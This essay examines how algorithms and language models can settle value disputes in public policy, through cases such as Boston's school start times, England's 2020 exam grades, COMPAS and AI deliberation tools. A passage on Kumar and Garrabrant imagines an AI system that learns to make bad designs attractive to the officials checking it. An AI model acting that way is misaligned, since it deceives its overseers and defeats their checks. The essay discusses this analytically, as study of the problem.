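Start times also affect the cost of buses, because one bus can serve several schools in a morning if they open at different times. In 1990 Boston divided its schools among three start times and promised to rotate them every five years, but it never did. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, found that elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods started later, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time.

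The three researchers, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), first set out to carry the same children to the same schools with fewer buses, a goal nearly everyone shared. The routes their algorithm produced needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for routes planned by hand. The school district cautiously removed only 50 buses in the first year, saving almost $5 million without lengthening the average ride.

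They then used the algorithm to choose start times. Changing the times could have reduced the fleet to 450 buses, but the district also wanted teenagers to start later, young children to get home before dark, and the inconvenient times to be spread more fairly. The school committee unanimously approved a policy with these aims in 2017. That December, parents saw the times proposed for their schools, which included a 7:15 start for some elementary schools.

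More than 80 parents, students and officials signed up to complain at one meeting, according to WGBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes For Elementary Students* (2017). Some asked who would pay for afternoon childcare. Superintendent Tommy Chang answered that the old start times had favoured white children. Only 10 per cent of white children started before 8:00, compared with 31 per cent of Black children and 27 per cent of Latino children. Under the plan, just under half of the elementary pupils in every group would start before 8:00.

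People could accept all these figures and still disagree about whether the plan was fair. It would have nearly closed the gap in early starts between Black and white children, but by giving more children in both groups an early start. The share of Black children starting early would have risen from 31 per cent to almost half. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Proposed Bell Times*, the local branch of the NAACP and two other groups argued that an equal distribution of changes is not equity. Parents of colour more often have low-paid jobs with fixed hours, so a school day that ends at 1:15 is harder on them. A routing algorithm can equalise early starts or, with the right data, hardship, but it can't determine which of them fairness requires.

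Chang dropped the plan on 22 December. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that the plan would have disrupted family schedules more than the district intended. As K-12 Dive reported, the researchers kept improving the bus routes, the part of the project with an agreed aim.

Joi Ito, who then directed the MIT Media Lab, had signed a newspaper article against the plan. He changed his mind after the researchers showed him a photograph of the protesters. As he recalls in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* (Ito, 2018), nearly all of them were white, although white families made up only about 15 per cent of the school population. He came to think that the plan was better for most people, and that parents might have accepted it if someone had explained the trade-offs. The photograph is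 weak evidence of who objected, since civil rights groups also opposed the plan. But Bertsimas and colleagues found that fewer families answered the district's survey at schools with more disadvantaged pupils. Both the survey and the protests may therefore have under-represented the families for whom the old start times were worst.

District officials chose one meaning of fairness and decided how much disruption was tolerable, and families learned of those choices only when they saw the result. The software did what the district asked, so this was not a technical failure. The district had also considered values, since it had consulted parents and made fairness one of its aims. But Chang told parents that the new times would be more racially balanced "because race was not used as a factor". Leaving race out of a calculation doesn't make the shares equal, and his explanation made it sound as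 if officials had made no choice about fairness. This was a mild form of technocratic closure, and it failed within weeks.

The algorithm also made it easier to see that even a small improvement in parents' average satisfaction would require many more buses. The *Boston Globe* later published a simulation in which readers could trade cost against students' health and parents' preferences. Ito thought the simulation would have been extremely useful from the start.

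### A second attempt in San Francisco

Delarue and Martin tried a different approach in San Francisco, where schools started at as many as 18 different times. They stopped looking for the single best schedule and used a rougher estimate of bus costs to produce a new schedule in tens of seconds instead of 30 minutes. They then gave policymakers a spreadsheet for narrowing down a few thousand affordable options by ticking boxes for different constraints. The district chose new times in April 2021 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches. A survey a year later suggested that most elementary school parents and staff approved.

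This is encouraging, but San Francisco had an easier problem. A state law already required later starts for older pupils, so nobody in the district had to settle whether teenagers' sleep should come first. Schools were also teaching online because of the pandemic, which gave the district a chance to start afresh. The people ticking the boxes were mostly officials, so the tool helped them see their own trade-offs but didn't let every affected family weigh in.

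Some failures of school bus planning have little to do with values. A Kentucky school district hired a company that used AI to cut its bus routes from 730 to 600, and the result was reportedly a "transportation disaster". Parents and officials had all wanted the children to arrive on time. *AI bus route fail* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, questions whether AI was to blame, because cutting that many routes makes the others longer no matter who does it. Boston's algorithm had found a similar saving, but the district sensibly took less than half of it at first.

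### England's exam grades

In March 2020, because of COVID-19, the British government cancelled England's school exams, including A levels, which largely determine university places. The exams regulator, Ofqual, had advised holding the exams with social distancing. The education secretary instead told it to have grades calculated, with a distribution similar to that of other years.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved, and ranked their students in each subject. A statistical model predicted how many of each grade a school would get, based on its past results and on how well that year's students had done in earlier exams. Students then received those grades in the order of their teachers' ranking. In small groups, where predictions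 are unreliable, the teachers' own grades counted for more.

Ofqual had a good reason not to rely on teachers' grades alone. Those grades would have raised the share of A*, the top A-level grade, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in one year, and some schools had graded more generously than others.

When the results came out in August, the model had lowered 39.1 per cent of about 700,000 teacher assessments and raised 2.2 per cent, according to AACRAO's *Almost 40% of Teacher A-Level Assessments Downgraded*. Students protested, and within days the government let them keep their teachers' grades if those were higher. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm".

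Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, gave a different explanation to MPs in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). He said the fundamental mistake was believing that the public would ever accept such grades. He asked the MPs to imagine 1,000 students who each have an 80 per cent chance of an A. In a normal year about 200 of them would have a bad day and get a B, and the model was meant to reproduce that.

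In his example, keeping the national results steady conflicts with getting individual grades right, though he did not spell this out. Suppose nothing in the data distinguishes these students. If the regulator gives all of them an A, 800 grades match what the exam would have produced and 200 are too high. To keep the national results steady, it has to give 200 students a B. About 160 of those would have earned an A in the exam, and about 160 of the 800 who receive an A would not have. The number of wrong grades rises from 200 to about 320, and about 160 students are worse off than if they had sat the exam.

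The steady distribution protects universities and the following year's candidates, who would otherwise compete against inflated grades, but the 160 students lose grades they deserved. Better software could spare them only if it had information about who would have had a bad day, which nobody had. How many students should lose a deserved grade to keep the results comparable is a question about values, and the government settled it when it asked for a steady distribution.

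The model also had ordinary technical faults. Private schools teach more small classes, so they gained more from the rule for small groups. Carr (2020) reported in *A-level results 2020* that their share of top grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools. Ofqual knew that the model would misjudge some excellent students at schools with poor past results, and left them to the appeals process. In its own tests, Ofqual counted a prediction as accurate if it was within one grade, but a student can lose a university place over one grade.

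Fixing these faults may not have been enough. In a written statement quoted by Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results 'impossible task', says Ofqual chair*, Taylor said that a "better" algorithm would not have made the results significantly more acceptable. He had an interest in saying so, since Ofqual designed the algorithm and ministers chose the policy. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) provides better evidence. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each used a different model, and all four lost public confidence and went back to teachers' grades. This makes a simple bug in England's version an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out a shared technical flaw, because the models had a lot in common, including their reliance on schools' past results.

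People also disagreed about whether the model was unfair to poorer students. Compared with teachers' grades, it reduced the proportion getting a C or better by 10.4 percentage points among poorer students and 8.3 among richer ones. Ofqual instead compared the results with those of previous years and found that the gaps between richer and poorer students had barely changed. Both comparisons were correct, and the choice between them depends on whether one thinks students were due their teachers' grades or the usual exam results. Scrapping the algorithm didn't remove private schools' advantage. Their share of A* grades still rose by nearly twice as much as that of state schools, according to Tes' *Private schools open gap despite U-turn*.

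The exam grading was a clearer type III error than the Boston plan. Ofqual tested about a dozen algorithms and looked for the most accurate one that did not disadvantage protected groups. Many students objected that their grades depended on how earlier students at their school had done, and greater accuracy could not resolve that objection. *Ex-Ofqual chair* (Booth, 2021) reports that Taylor later called it a "gross miscalculation" about what was a reasonable way to treat people.

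### The COMPAS risk score

American courts use COMPAS to help make decisions such as whether to grant bail or parole. It rates a defendant's risk from 1 to 10, based on their criminal record and a questionnaire. For *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica took the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether police arrested them again within two years. Among those who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants.

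Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given rating meant much the same for Black and white defendants. Police rearrested 63 per cent of the Black defendants rated medium or high risk and 59 per cent of the white defendants with those ratings. ProPublica and Northpointe used different measures of fairness, and the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that a score generally cannot satisfy both.

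Her proof relates four quantities. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group who will reoffend. Precision is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who will not reoffend. By definition:

false-positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − miss rate)

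Suppose a score has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 600 people. Half of the first group and a fifth of the second will reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70%) | 210 | 84 |
| Everyone flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Flagged but will not reoffend | 140 | 56 |
| Will not reoffend | 300 | 480 |
| False-positive rate | 140 ÷ 300 = 47% | 56 ÷ 480 = 12% |

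A harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the second, although the score is equally precise in both. A more accurate score would narrow the gap. With a precision of 0.9 and a miss rate of 0.1, the false-positive rates would be 10 and 2.5 per cent, but the ratio would still be four to one because it depends only on the base rates.

The designers could instead make the false-positive rates equal. If both were 30 per cent and the miss rate stayed at 30 per cent, precision would be 70 per cent in the first group and only 37 per cent in the second. A judge would then have to know which group a defendant belonged to in order to interpret a flag. Improving the model does not remove this choice between measures unless its predictions become perfect or the two groups reoffend at the same rate.

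Defendants who would not have reoffended have reason to care most about false positives, while a judge who relies on the score wants it to mean the same thing for everyone. In its answer to ProPublica, Northpointe assumed that the judge's measure was the right one. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not resolve this dispute over fairness when it ruled in 2016 that judges may consider COMPAS at sentencing if they receive written warnings about its limits and it doesn't determine the sentence.

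Some of the criticism concerned facts. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) that COMPAS predicted correctly about 65 per cent of the time, and that a simple formula using only age and number of past convictions did as well. ProPublica's data recorded arrests rather than crimes, so if police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will appear to reoffend more. Better data could correct the base rates and so change how severe the conflict is.

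The same arithmetic applies to a judge who sorts defendants by instinct. Judges made this trade-off for centuries, but nobody could calculate it, and people began to argue about it openly only after a company turned the judgement into a number. COMPAS's makers unintentionally helped expose a choice about values.

### How a goal becomes a target

Designers often make such choices without thinking of them as ethical. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), report on six months Passi spent with a company's data science team. One of its projects was for a business that supplied car dealers with the names of people who wanted a loan but had poor credit. Managers wanted "better" names, but a computer can't predict whether a name is good until somebody defines "good". The team eventually chose to predict whether a person's credit score was above a certain level,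 partly because of what data it could get.

Somebody with a low credit score and a steady job might have repaid the loan, but would count as a bad prospect under this definition. Passi and Barocas found that the team kept renegotiating the problem in response to data, cost and business needs, and rarely discussed the ethics of the alternatives. An auditor who later checked whether the model predicted credit scores equally well for men and women would miss the most important decision, which was to use those scores to define a good prospect. The study covers only one team, so it doesn't show how common this is, but the pressures the team faced are ordinary.

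In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make a broader argument against "predictive optimization", which means using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and making a decision about them based on the prediction. They examined eight consequential uses, including COMPAS, and found that the same seven objections applied to all of them. For example, the available data may not measure what people care about, and a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A defendant who is likely to miss a court date may need a text reminder rather than detention, but an algorithm that ranks defendants by risk, for a judge who can only detain or release them, leaves out that option. They conclude that developers should have to prove such systems legitimate before anyone uses them.

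Some evidence points the other way. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City bail records to simulate an algorithm deciding whom to release before trial. They estimated that it could reduce the jail population by up to 42 per cent with no increase in crime, or reduce crime by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people. People who want fewer in jail and people who want less crime could both support some version of that. These results are simulated, and real judges may override an algorithm's advice. But refusing to use predictions would also harm the people held unnecessarily.

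### Governments begin to use language models

With a language model, officials can now turn a goal into a target by describing a task in a sentence, without a data science team. The wording of that sentence may settle the contested question.

In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that President Trump's Department of Government Efficiency had built an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and identify those that the law does not require. Its developers expected to eliminate about half of the regulations. Whether a statute requires a rule is mostly a technical question, and staff at one agency said the tool had made mistakes on it. But Congress often lets agencies decide how much protection to give, so a safety rule that no statute requires may still be one that most people want. Even if the tool were perfectly accurate, officials would make a type III error if they treated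 its list as a list of rules to abolish, because they would be leaving out the political question of which rules to keep.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that the department's top lawyer had told staff the rules needed only to be "good enough". Speed is a reasonable aim for routine rules. But when a rule must weigh safety against cost, the first draft will already strike some balance between them, and officials in a hurry may not ask where it came from.

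The British government announced in May 2025 that Consult, a tool that uses a language model, had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, with results nearly identical to those of officials. It hopes such tools will save 75,000 days of work a year. Sorting responses is close to a structured problem, and a tool that processes every response may pick up an objection that a tired official would skip. But it would be a mistake to treat the number of responses on a theme as a measure of its importance, because five reports of an injury may matter more than 1,900 complaints about the price. And since the tool's results closely match those of officials, it may also miss the same things they do.

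Political leaders ask for advice too. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often consulted AI services for a second opinion, and that he sometimes asked whether his government should think the exact opposite. That kind of question invites a government to reconsider its decision. None of these reports shows that a language model changed a government's decision about values, so they are evidence only that the error could occur.

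Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, criticises the belief that AI can offer "apolitical" solutions to social problems. He compares three tasks. Predicting when a machine will break down has an uncontroversial goal and method. Helping pupils learn is an agreed goal, but people disagree about methods such as collecting data on children's behaviour and friendships. Making "better political decisions" is not an agreed goal, because people mean different things by "better". Rehak argues that an optimizer needs an agreed objective before it can start, so expecting it to supply that agreement is circular.

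Language models can now do more than he thought, but his argument doesn't depend on his low opinion of them. He does separate the political stage from the technical one too neatly, because people sometimes need the calculation to discover what they disagree about. In Boston, nobody could hold an informed argument about start times until the researchers had worked out what each option would cost.

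### Whether models flag disagreement

A language model could avoid the error by pointing out that a question is contested, but evidence on how often models do this is mixed. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the AI company Anthropic gave several models pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints and measured how often the answers acknowledged counterarguments. Claude Opus 4.1 did so 46 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 28 per cent of the time, with two competitors' models in between. Many of the requests asked for one side's case, and a one-sided essay is a reasonable response to such a request. Anthropic was also testing its own products, and all these models have since been superseded.

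Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, compared a model's preferences with those of experts. He asked 23 specialists in education and related fields to rate 48 principles for AI in teaching, and they reached consensus on 29 in the main round. For each of the 48 principles, he wrote one scenario that followed it, one that was neutral and one that violated it. He then had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, compare every pair of the 144 scenarios ten times, for a total of 102,960 comparisons.

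The model's choices were very consistent. Only 22 of 10,000 sets of three scenarios formed a loop, in which it chose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. A single score for each scenario predicted about 93 per cent of its choices. Where the experts agreed, for instance that pupils should discover patterns for themselves, its choices mostly matched their view.

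The experts were most divided about emotion. Seventeen of them answered a follow-up question on what an AI system should do about a pupil under stress. One preferred that it give emotional support directly, eight preferred that it refer the pupil to a human, and eight said both approaches could be right, depending on the context. GPT-5.1 favoured scenarios about emotion more than those on any other topic, choosing them in 60 per cent of comparisons. Autenrieth concludes that the model takes coherent positions on contested questions rather than remaining neutral.

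His design makes that conclusion too easy to reach. He instructed the model to answer only "A" or "B", so it could not say that experts disagree or ask about the pupil. It could show indifference by splitting its ten answers evenly, which happened for about 10 per cent of pairs. But many pairs set an attractive scenario against an obviously bad one, such as presenting Western culture as superior, and a firm choice there reveals nothing about contested questions. The 60 per cent for emotional topics was also not far above the 56 per cent for principles of learning on which all the experts agreed. The model differed from the experts mainly where they were divided, which is unsurprising because no single answer can match a divided panel.

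The study shows what can happen when a developer builds a forced choice into a product. If a tutoring program must either comfort a pupil or call a teacher, and it runs on GPT-5.1, it may consistently favour one view where the experts disagree. The tests were all in German and on one model, so other models may lean differently.

Language models do better when they can hold a conversation. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, tested this on a small version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools, three start times and 59,049 possible schedules. One model played a principal, parent or official with hidden preferences, and a second tried to find the schedule that person would like best. Over nearly 3,500 conversations, the second model found the best schedule 65 per cent of the time when the two could talk back and forth, but only 17 per cent of the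 time after a single exchange, even though the simulated person tried to explain everything at the start.

That is good evidence that a system should ask before it optimizes, at least when it serves one person with consistent preferences. The parents and officials at the Boston meeting could each have had such a conversation and ended up with different schedules.

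## Can the error be avoided, by institutions and by AI systems?

People who want different things still have to decide together which problem to work on. Policy scholars have devised several methods for this, most of which take longer than commissioning another study. Engineers have begun to build AI systems that could speed up parts of the process, but in every design someone still has the power to frame the question.

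### Finding the problem before solving it

Problem structuring means bringing out rival definitions of a problem before openly choosing which one to work on. As a rule of thumb, Hoppe advises officials to treat every problem as unstructured at first, even one that looks as simple as paving a road, and then work towards a more structured definition. He also advises them to spend up to a third or half of their analysis and design time on finding the right problem. He would rather have an approximate solution to that problem than a complete solution to the wrong one.

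Officials begin by asking why people find the situation a mess. With nuclear waste, they might hear from residents who distrust the ministry, power companies whose storage pools are filling up, and campaigners who oppose new reactors. Official statistics are a poor guide at this stage because governments mostly collect them on problems they already recognise. Hoppe recommends combining them with the stories of front-line staff and the people affected, especially if the government's own rules may be causing the trouble.

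Next, officials try out several definitions of the problem without committing to any. Hoppe calls this experimenting with frames, and he counts an expert's causal model as one experiment. Modeling the groundwater frames the waste as a leakage problem, while mapping which districts already host dangerous facilities frames it as a fairness problem.

Officials then split the problem into parts. Hoppe's example is drug addiction, which a government can divide into law enforcement, public health, and keeping services for addicts away from schools and parks. A government could likewise divide the nuclear waste problem into the questions of how fast containers corrode, who pays, which communities may refuse, and where the waste stays in the meantime. The type III error can easily return, because officials may solve the parts that have technical answers and never get back to the others. Hoppe expects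 people to fight over how to divide a contested problem, and wants them to challenge the main assumptions behind each other's definitions as they do.

Finally, politicians choose a definition of the problem. Hoppe says this choice is always political, although analysis should inform it. He considers a definition good if it promises a real improvement to most people with a stake. This test gives little protection against an unfair waste store, since most people gain from the store and one district bears the burden. Hoppe does ask that sacrifices be shared fairly, but only where no improvement is possible. He bases his rules on studies of how policy designers work, and doesn't report a trial of whether officials who follow them solve the wrong problem less often.

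### Keeping disagreement in view

Stirling's multicriteria mapping uses scores and weights like those for the three waste sites, but it doesn't combine them into one answer. In the late 1990s he and Sue Mayer tried it with twelve people from different sides of the British debate over genetically modified crops. Each participant started with six ways of growing oilseed rape and could add others. They chose their own criteria and weights, and scored every option under both optimistic and pessimistic assumptions. Stirling and Mayer then compared the rankings and examined why they differed.

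For the waste sites, such a map would show a minister that another geological study might sway the taxpayers but not the residents. The minister would still have to choose a site. The method also depends on whom the researchers interview, because a view that no interviewee holds won't appear on the map.

Eefje Cuppen developed a method in the Netherlands called constructive conflict, which Hoppe considers one of the most systematic ways to expose people's assumptions. The organisers choose participants for their views rather than for the organisations they represent. For a Dutch dialogue on energy from biomass in 2007 and 2008, they collected 200 statements from the public debate and cut them to 60. They asked 75 people with a professional interest to rank these by how much they agreed with each. A statistical analysis grouped the rankings into six perspectives, and the organisers invited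 equal numbers of people from each, regardless of how common it was.

Participants first worked out their arguments in like-minded groups, then had them challenged in mixed groups. Their disagreement about whether biomass was sustainable turned out to be partly due to comparing it with different things, such as fossil fuels, other renewable energy or other uses of the same plants. They eventually agreed on criteria for sustainability but produced three visions of the future, which nobody forced them to merge.

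About 30 people took part, but only 11 came to the last workshop. The group also ran out of time before it could identify policies that suited more than one perspective. Everyone had a professional interest in biomass, so the dialogue didn't test how the method works with residents who might have to live beside a plant.

Pielke distinguishes four roles for experts. A "pure scientist" publishes findings and leaves others to use them, while a "science arbiter" answers factual questions from decision makers. An "issue advocate" argues for one course of action. An "honest broker" sets out a range of options and lets decision makers choose according to their own values. When a tornado is coming, a science arbiter is enough. In a dispute over values, Pielke accepts advocates who admit their role, but he also wants some experts to act as honest brokers, preferably in committees whose members hold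 different views.

The broker still has to decide which options to list, and even an honest comparison misleads the public if it leaves out an option that many people want. Anyone affected should therefore be able to add options to the list.

### What participation achieves

In 2008 the US National Research Council reviewed the evidence on public participation in environmental decisions. It concluded that participation, when organisers do it well, improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions and makes people better able to take part in later ones, but warned that it can also do more harm than good. The conclusion can be tested because the council named practices that agencies can check in advance, rather than using "well" to mean "successfully". These practices include having a clear purpose, enough money and staff, and a commitment to use what the agency hears.

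Much of the evidence comes from case studies, and agencies don't choose at random where to consult. Research on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people discuss an issue and make recommendations, is also mixed. It suggests that assemblies can bring opinions together or polarise them, and lead to better or worse decisions (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*).

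Ireland's assembly is an encouraging case because it dealt with abortion, Pielke's example of a dispute that facts can't settle. It had 99 randomly chosen citizens, and in 2017 a majority of 64 per cent recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. The next year 66.4 per cent of voters removed the constitutional ban. The country carried out the decision, although a third of voters had opposed it. Opinion was changing before the assembly met, so nobody can say how much difference the assembly made.

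Participation can also change an algorithm. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States revised its formula for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s the formula used patients' waiting time and the number of years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and neglected medical urgency. After several rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. But the process took 20 years, longer than many people with failing kidneys can wait.

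### Giving the system only technical tasks

One cautious way to use AI is to give it only tasks whose success doesn't depend on human judgment, such as proving a theorem that a program can check. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant call for more work on systems that don't model people's preferences or judgments. They imagine a very capable system that designs public transport for a new city. Officials test it on invented cities and like the results. If the system has learnt what people approve of, its designs may only look good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who prepares for a test by studying past papers instead of the subject.

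Suppose that 70 per cent of the system's designs are good, and that officials approve nine in ten good designs and one in ten bad ones. An approved design is then about 95 per cent likely to be good. If the system has learnt to make bad designs attractive, so that officials approve eight in ten of them, the figure falls to about 72 per cent. Officials are better able to check the work of a system that has no information about them. Such a system would also be less able to manipulate them, so it could hardly have changed people's minds as the AI systems did in the British persuasion experiment.

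Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that somebody would still have to turn useful aims into exact tasks. In a policy dispute, a type III error occurs at this step. If a ministry asks only for the safest rock, such a system will return site A. It can't detect that the dispute is about fairness, because the task doesn't mention fairness and the system has no knowledge of people that would let it infer this. The official who worded the task has already decided that safety comes first, and a reliable answer may make that decision look like a technical finding.

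Telling a language model to discuss only geology doesn't confine it in this sense, since it has learnt from human writing. Some tasks, such as designing transport for people, are hard even to specify without modelling people. Confinement suits narrower work, such as estimating how fast a container corrodes. The ministry could publish the exact wording of each task beside a list of the questions it has not given to the system, so that residents can object to how the ministry sorted them.

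### Returning several options

An AI system can search more widely without choosing for anyone if it returns several options and the weight at which the top-ranked option changes. For the three sites, that was a fairness weight of 0.233. The system could also look for sites that both sides would accept, such as D, and let each party ask what would have to change for its preferred site to rank first.

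Even this kind of report can close a dispute if it includes the wrong summary. With the safety weight fixed at 0.45, the fairness weight can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.55. Site A ranks first in the lowest 42 per cent of that range and Site B in the other 58 per cent. If the system reported that "B is best in 58 per cent of cases", a hurried minister might conclude that B is more likely to be the right choice. That would follow only if every weight in the range were equally justified, and nobody has agreed to that.

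Another difficulty is the number of trade-offs. Three possible weights for each of the fourteen measures in the 1986 American analysis would produce nearly 4.8 million combinations, so somebody has to decide which ones people see. Hoppe observes that formal analyses with many criteria appear more often in handbooks than in government, because they raise dilemmas that politicians have to settle by bargaining. And no weight the system tries can represent a district's right to refuse.

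### Representing several positions

Language models can express such a position in words. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to represent people who disagree. Suppose someone asks whether the state may put a waste store in a district that refuses it:

- An "Overton pluralistic" model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable.
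- A "steerably pluralistic" model answers from whichever viewpoint the user selects, such as that of the residents.
- A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do. If 60 per cent of them say yes, it says yes 60 per cent of the time.

Matching the population helps predict a survey but is an odd way to give advice. If 1,000 councils asked the question, about 600 would hear yes and 400 would hear no, for reasons unrelated to their districts. Steering could help residents prepare for a hearing, but a ministry might consult the simulated residents instead of the real ones. Showing the whole range of reasonable answers fits a public dispute best, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. Developers could exclude people with a legitimate objection, or include too many views and repeat the mistake of President Mbeki's AIDS panel.

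Sorensen and colleagues found signs that the usual training makes a model's answers less like the spread of answers people give in surveys. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues later asked 1,209 Americans whether they found their own views in answers from eight models (*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, 2025). The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 means an answer represents every viewpoint.

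Models also represent minority opinions slightly less well when they summarise public comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test of 18 models on 1,000 opinions about tariffs and 1,000 about how AI changes people's lives. Participants said whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and a separate program scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary captured each opinion. Scores were lower for participants who said their opinion differed, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The gap between randomly chosen groups was at most 0.002. The program's scores agreed only moderately with human ratings, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

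A developer could ask for a short list of statements that represent different groups instead of a single summary. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes one such approach, generative social choice. Its inventors, Sara Fish and colleagues, used it to produce five statements on abortion policy, and 84 of 100 Americans in a trial felt very well represented by at least one of them.

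The method guarantees groups statements in proportion to their size. With five statements, it protects groups that share a position and make up at least a fifth of the participants. If 10,000 people discuss a waste store and 200 of them live next to the site, those 200 are only 2 per cent, and the method would need 50 statements to guarantee them one. The people with the most to lose may be few, so the organisers of the Dutch biomass dialogue handled this better by giving every perspective the same number of seats.

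### Letting a machine write the common ground

Some researchers want AI to help people reach agreement as well as describe their differences. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of about five people in Britain each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select the leading statements, which the members then ranked themselves. The members wrote criticisms of the winner, and the machine used them to revise the statement.

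The experiments involved 5,734 people. Groups preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. Discussion through the machine also left groups less divided. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not move closer together.

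The machine's statements didn't simply reflect the majority's opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Even so, participants' own views shifted more often towards the majority. In a separate trial with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for making it easier to seek asylum rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change, which suggests the method has less effect on entrenched disputes.

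The machine doesn't seem to win agreement by being vague. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures a statement's ambiguity by whether readers agree on what it permits. If a share *x* of readers judge that it permits a given action, its ambiguity score for that action is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly. The machine's more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while the amount of disagreement hardly changed. Ambiguity didn't help statements win support from opposing camps in four online consultations either.

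These results count against the suspicion, but they come from a language model standing in for readers, and its scores matched those of real people only moderately in the one test that compared them. The measure may be more useful as a warning. Suppose a group endorses the statement "The waste should go to a safe site, with fair treatment for the people nearby". If 60 per cent of readers think this allows the state to override a district that refuses, the score for that action is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96. Organisers could run this check with real readers before a minister cites the statement as the public's decision.

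A consensus written by a machine can itself be a form of technocratic closure. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), for instance, prompts a model to count the opinions and then write a "single, coherent consensus view" that respects the majority's decision. This could present the view of a narrow majority as everyone's. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a more basic objection from Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation and that Habermas himself did not want discussion steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record several opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. A statement can be worded that way, but they trained the machine to maximise endorsement, and a frank list of differences may not be the statement people endorse most.

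The machine also has no means of checking facts, so a group that is wrong about the groundwater may get a well-written statement that repeats the mistake. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue, in a letter to *Science* summarised in MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, that participants may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood its design and thought it more objective than it was. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A town that used the machine might therefore hear too little from residents who distrust the technology.

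Tessler and colleagues have since considered how to include far more people. They warn that statements a machine writes to win endorsement from thousands might be short and bland, and suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, each table would agree on a statement, and the machine would then look for common ground among the tables. This makes the result easier to check, because residents can read the statements at every stage. But a view held by 100 residents could disappear at the first stage if they were spread evenly, one to a table, and every table left it out.

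*Habermolt* (2026) proposes to save people's time by letting AI representatives deliberate for them. That might be acceptable for minor decisions such as the colour of a bus, but a resident whose AI representative has agreed to a waste store can still reasonably object that nobody consulted her.

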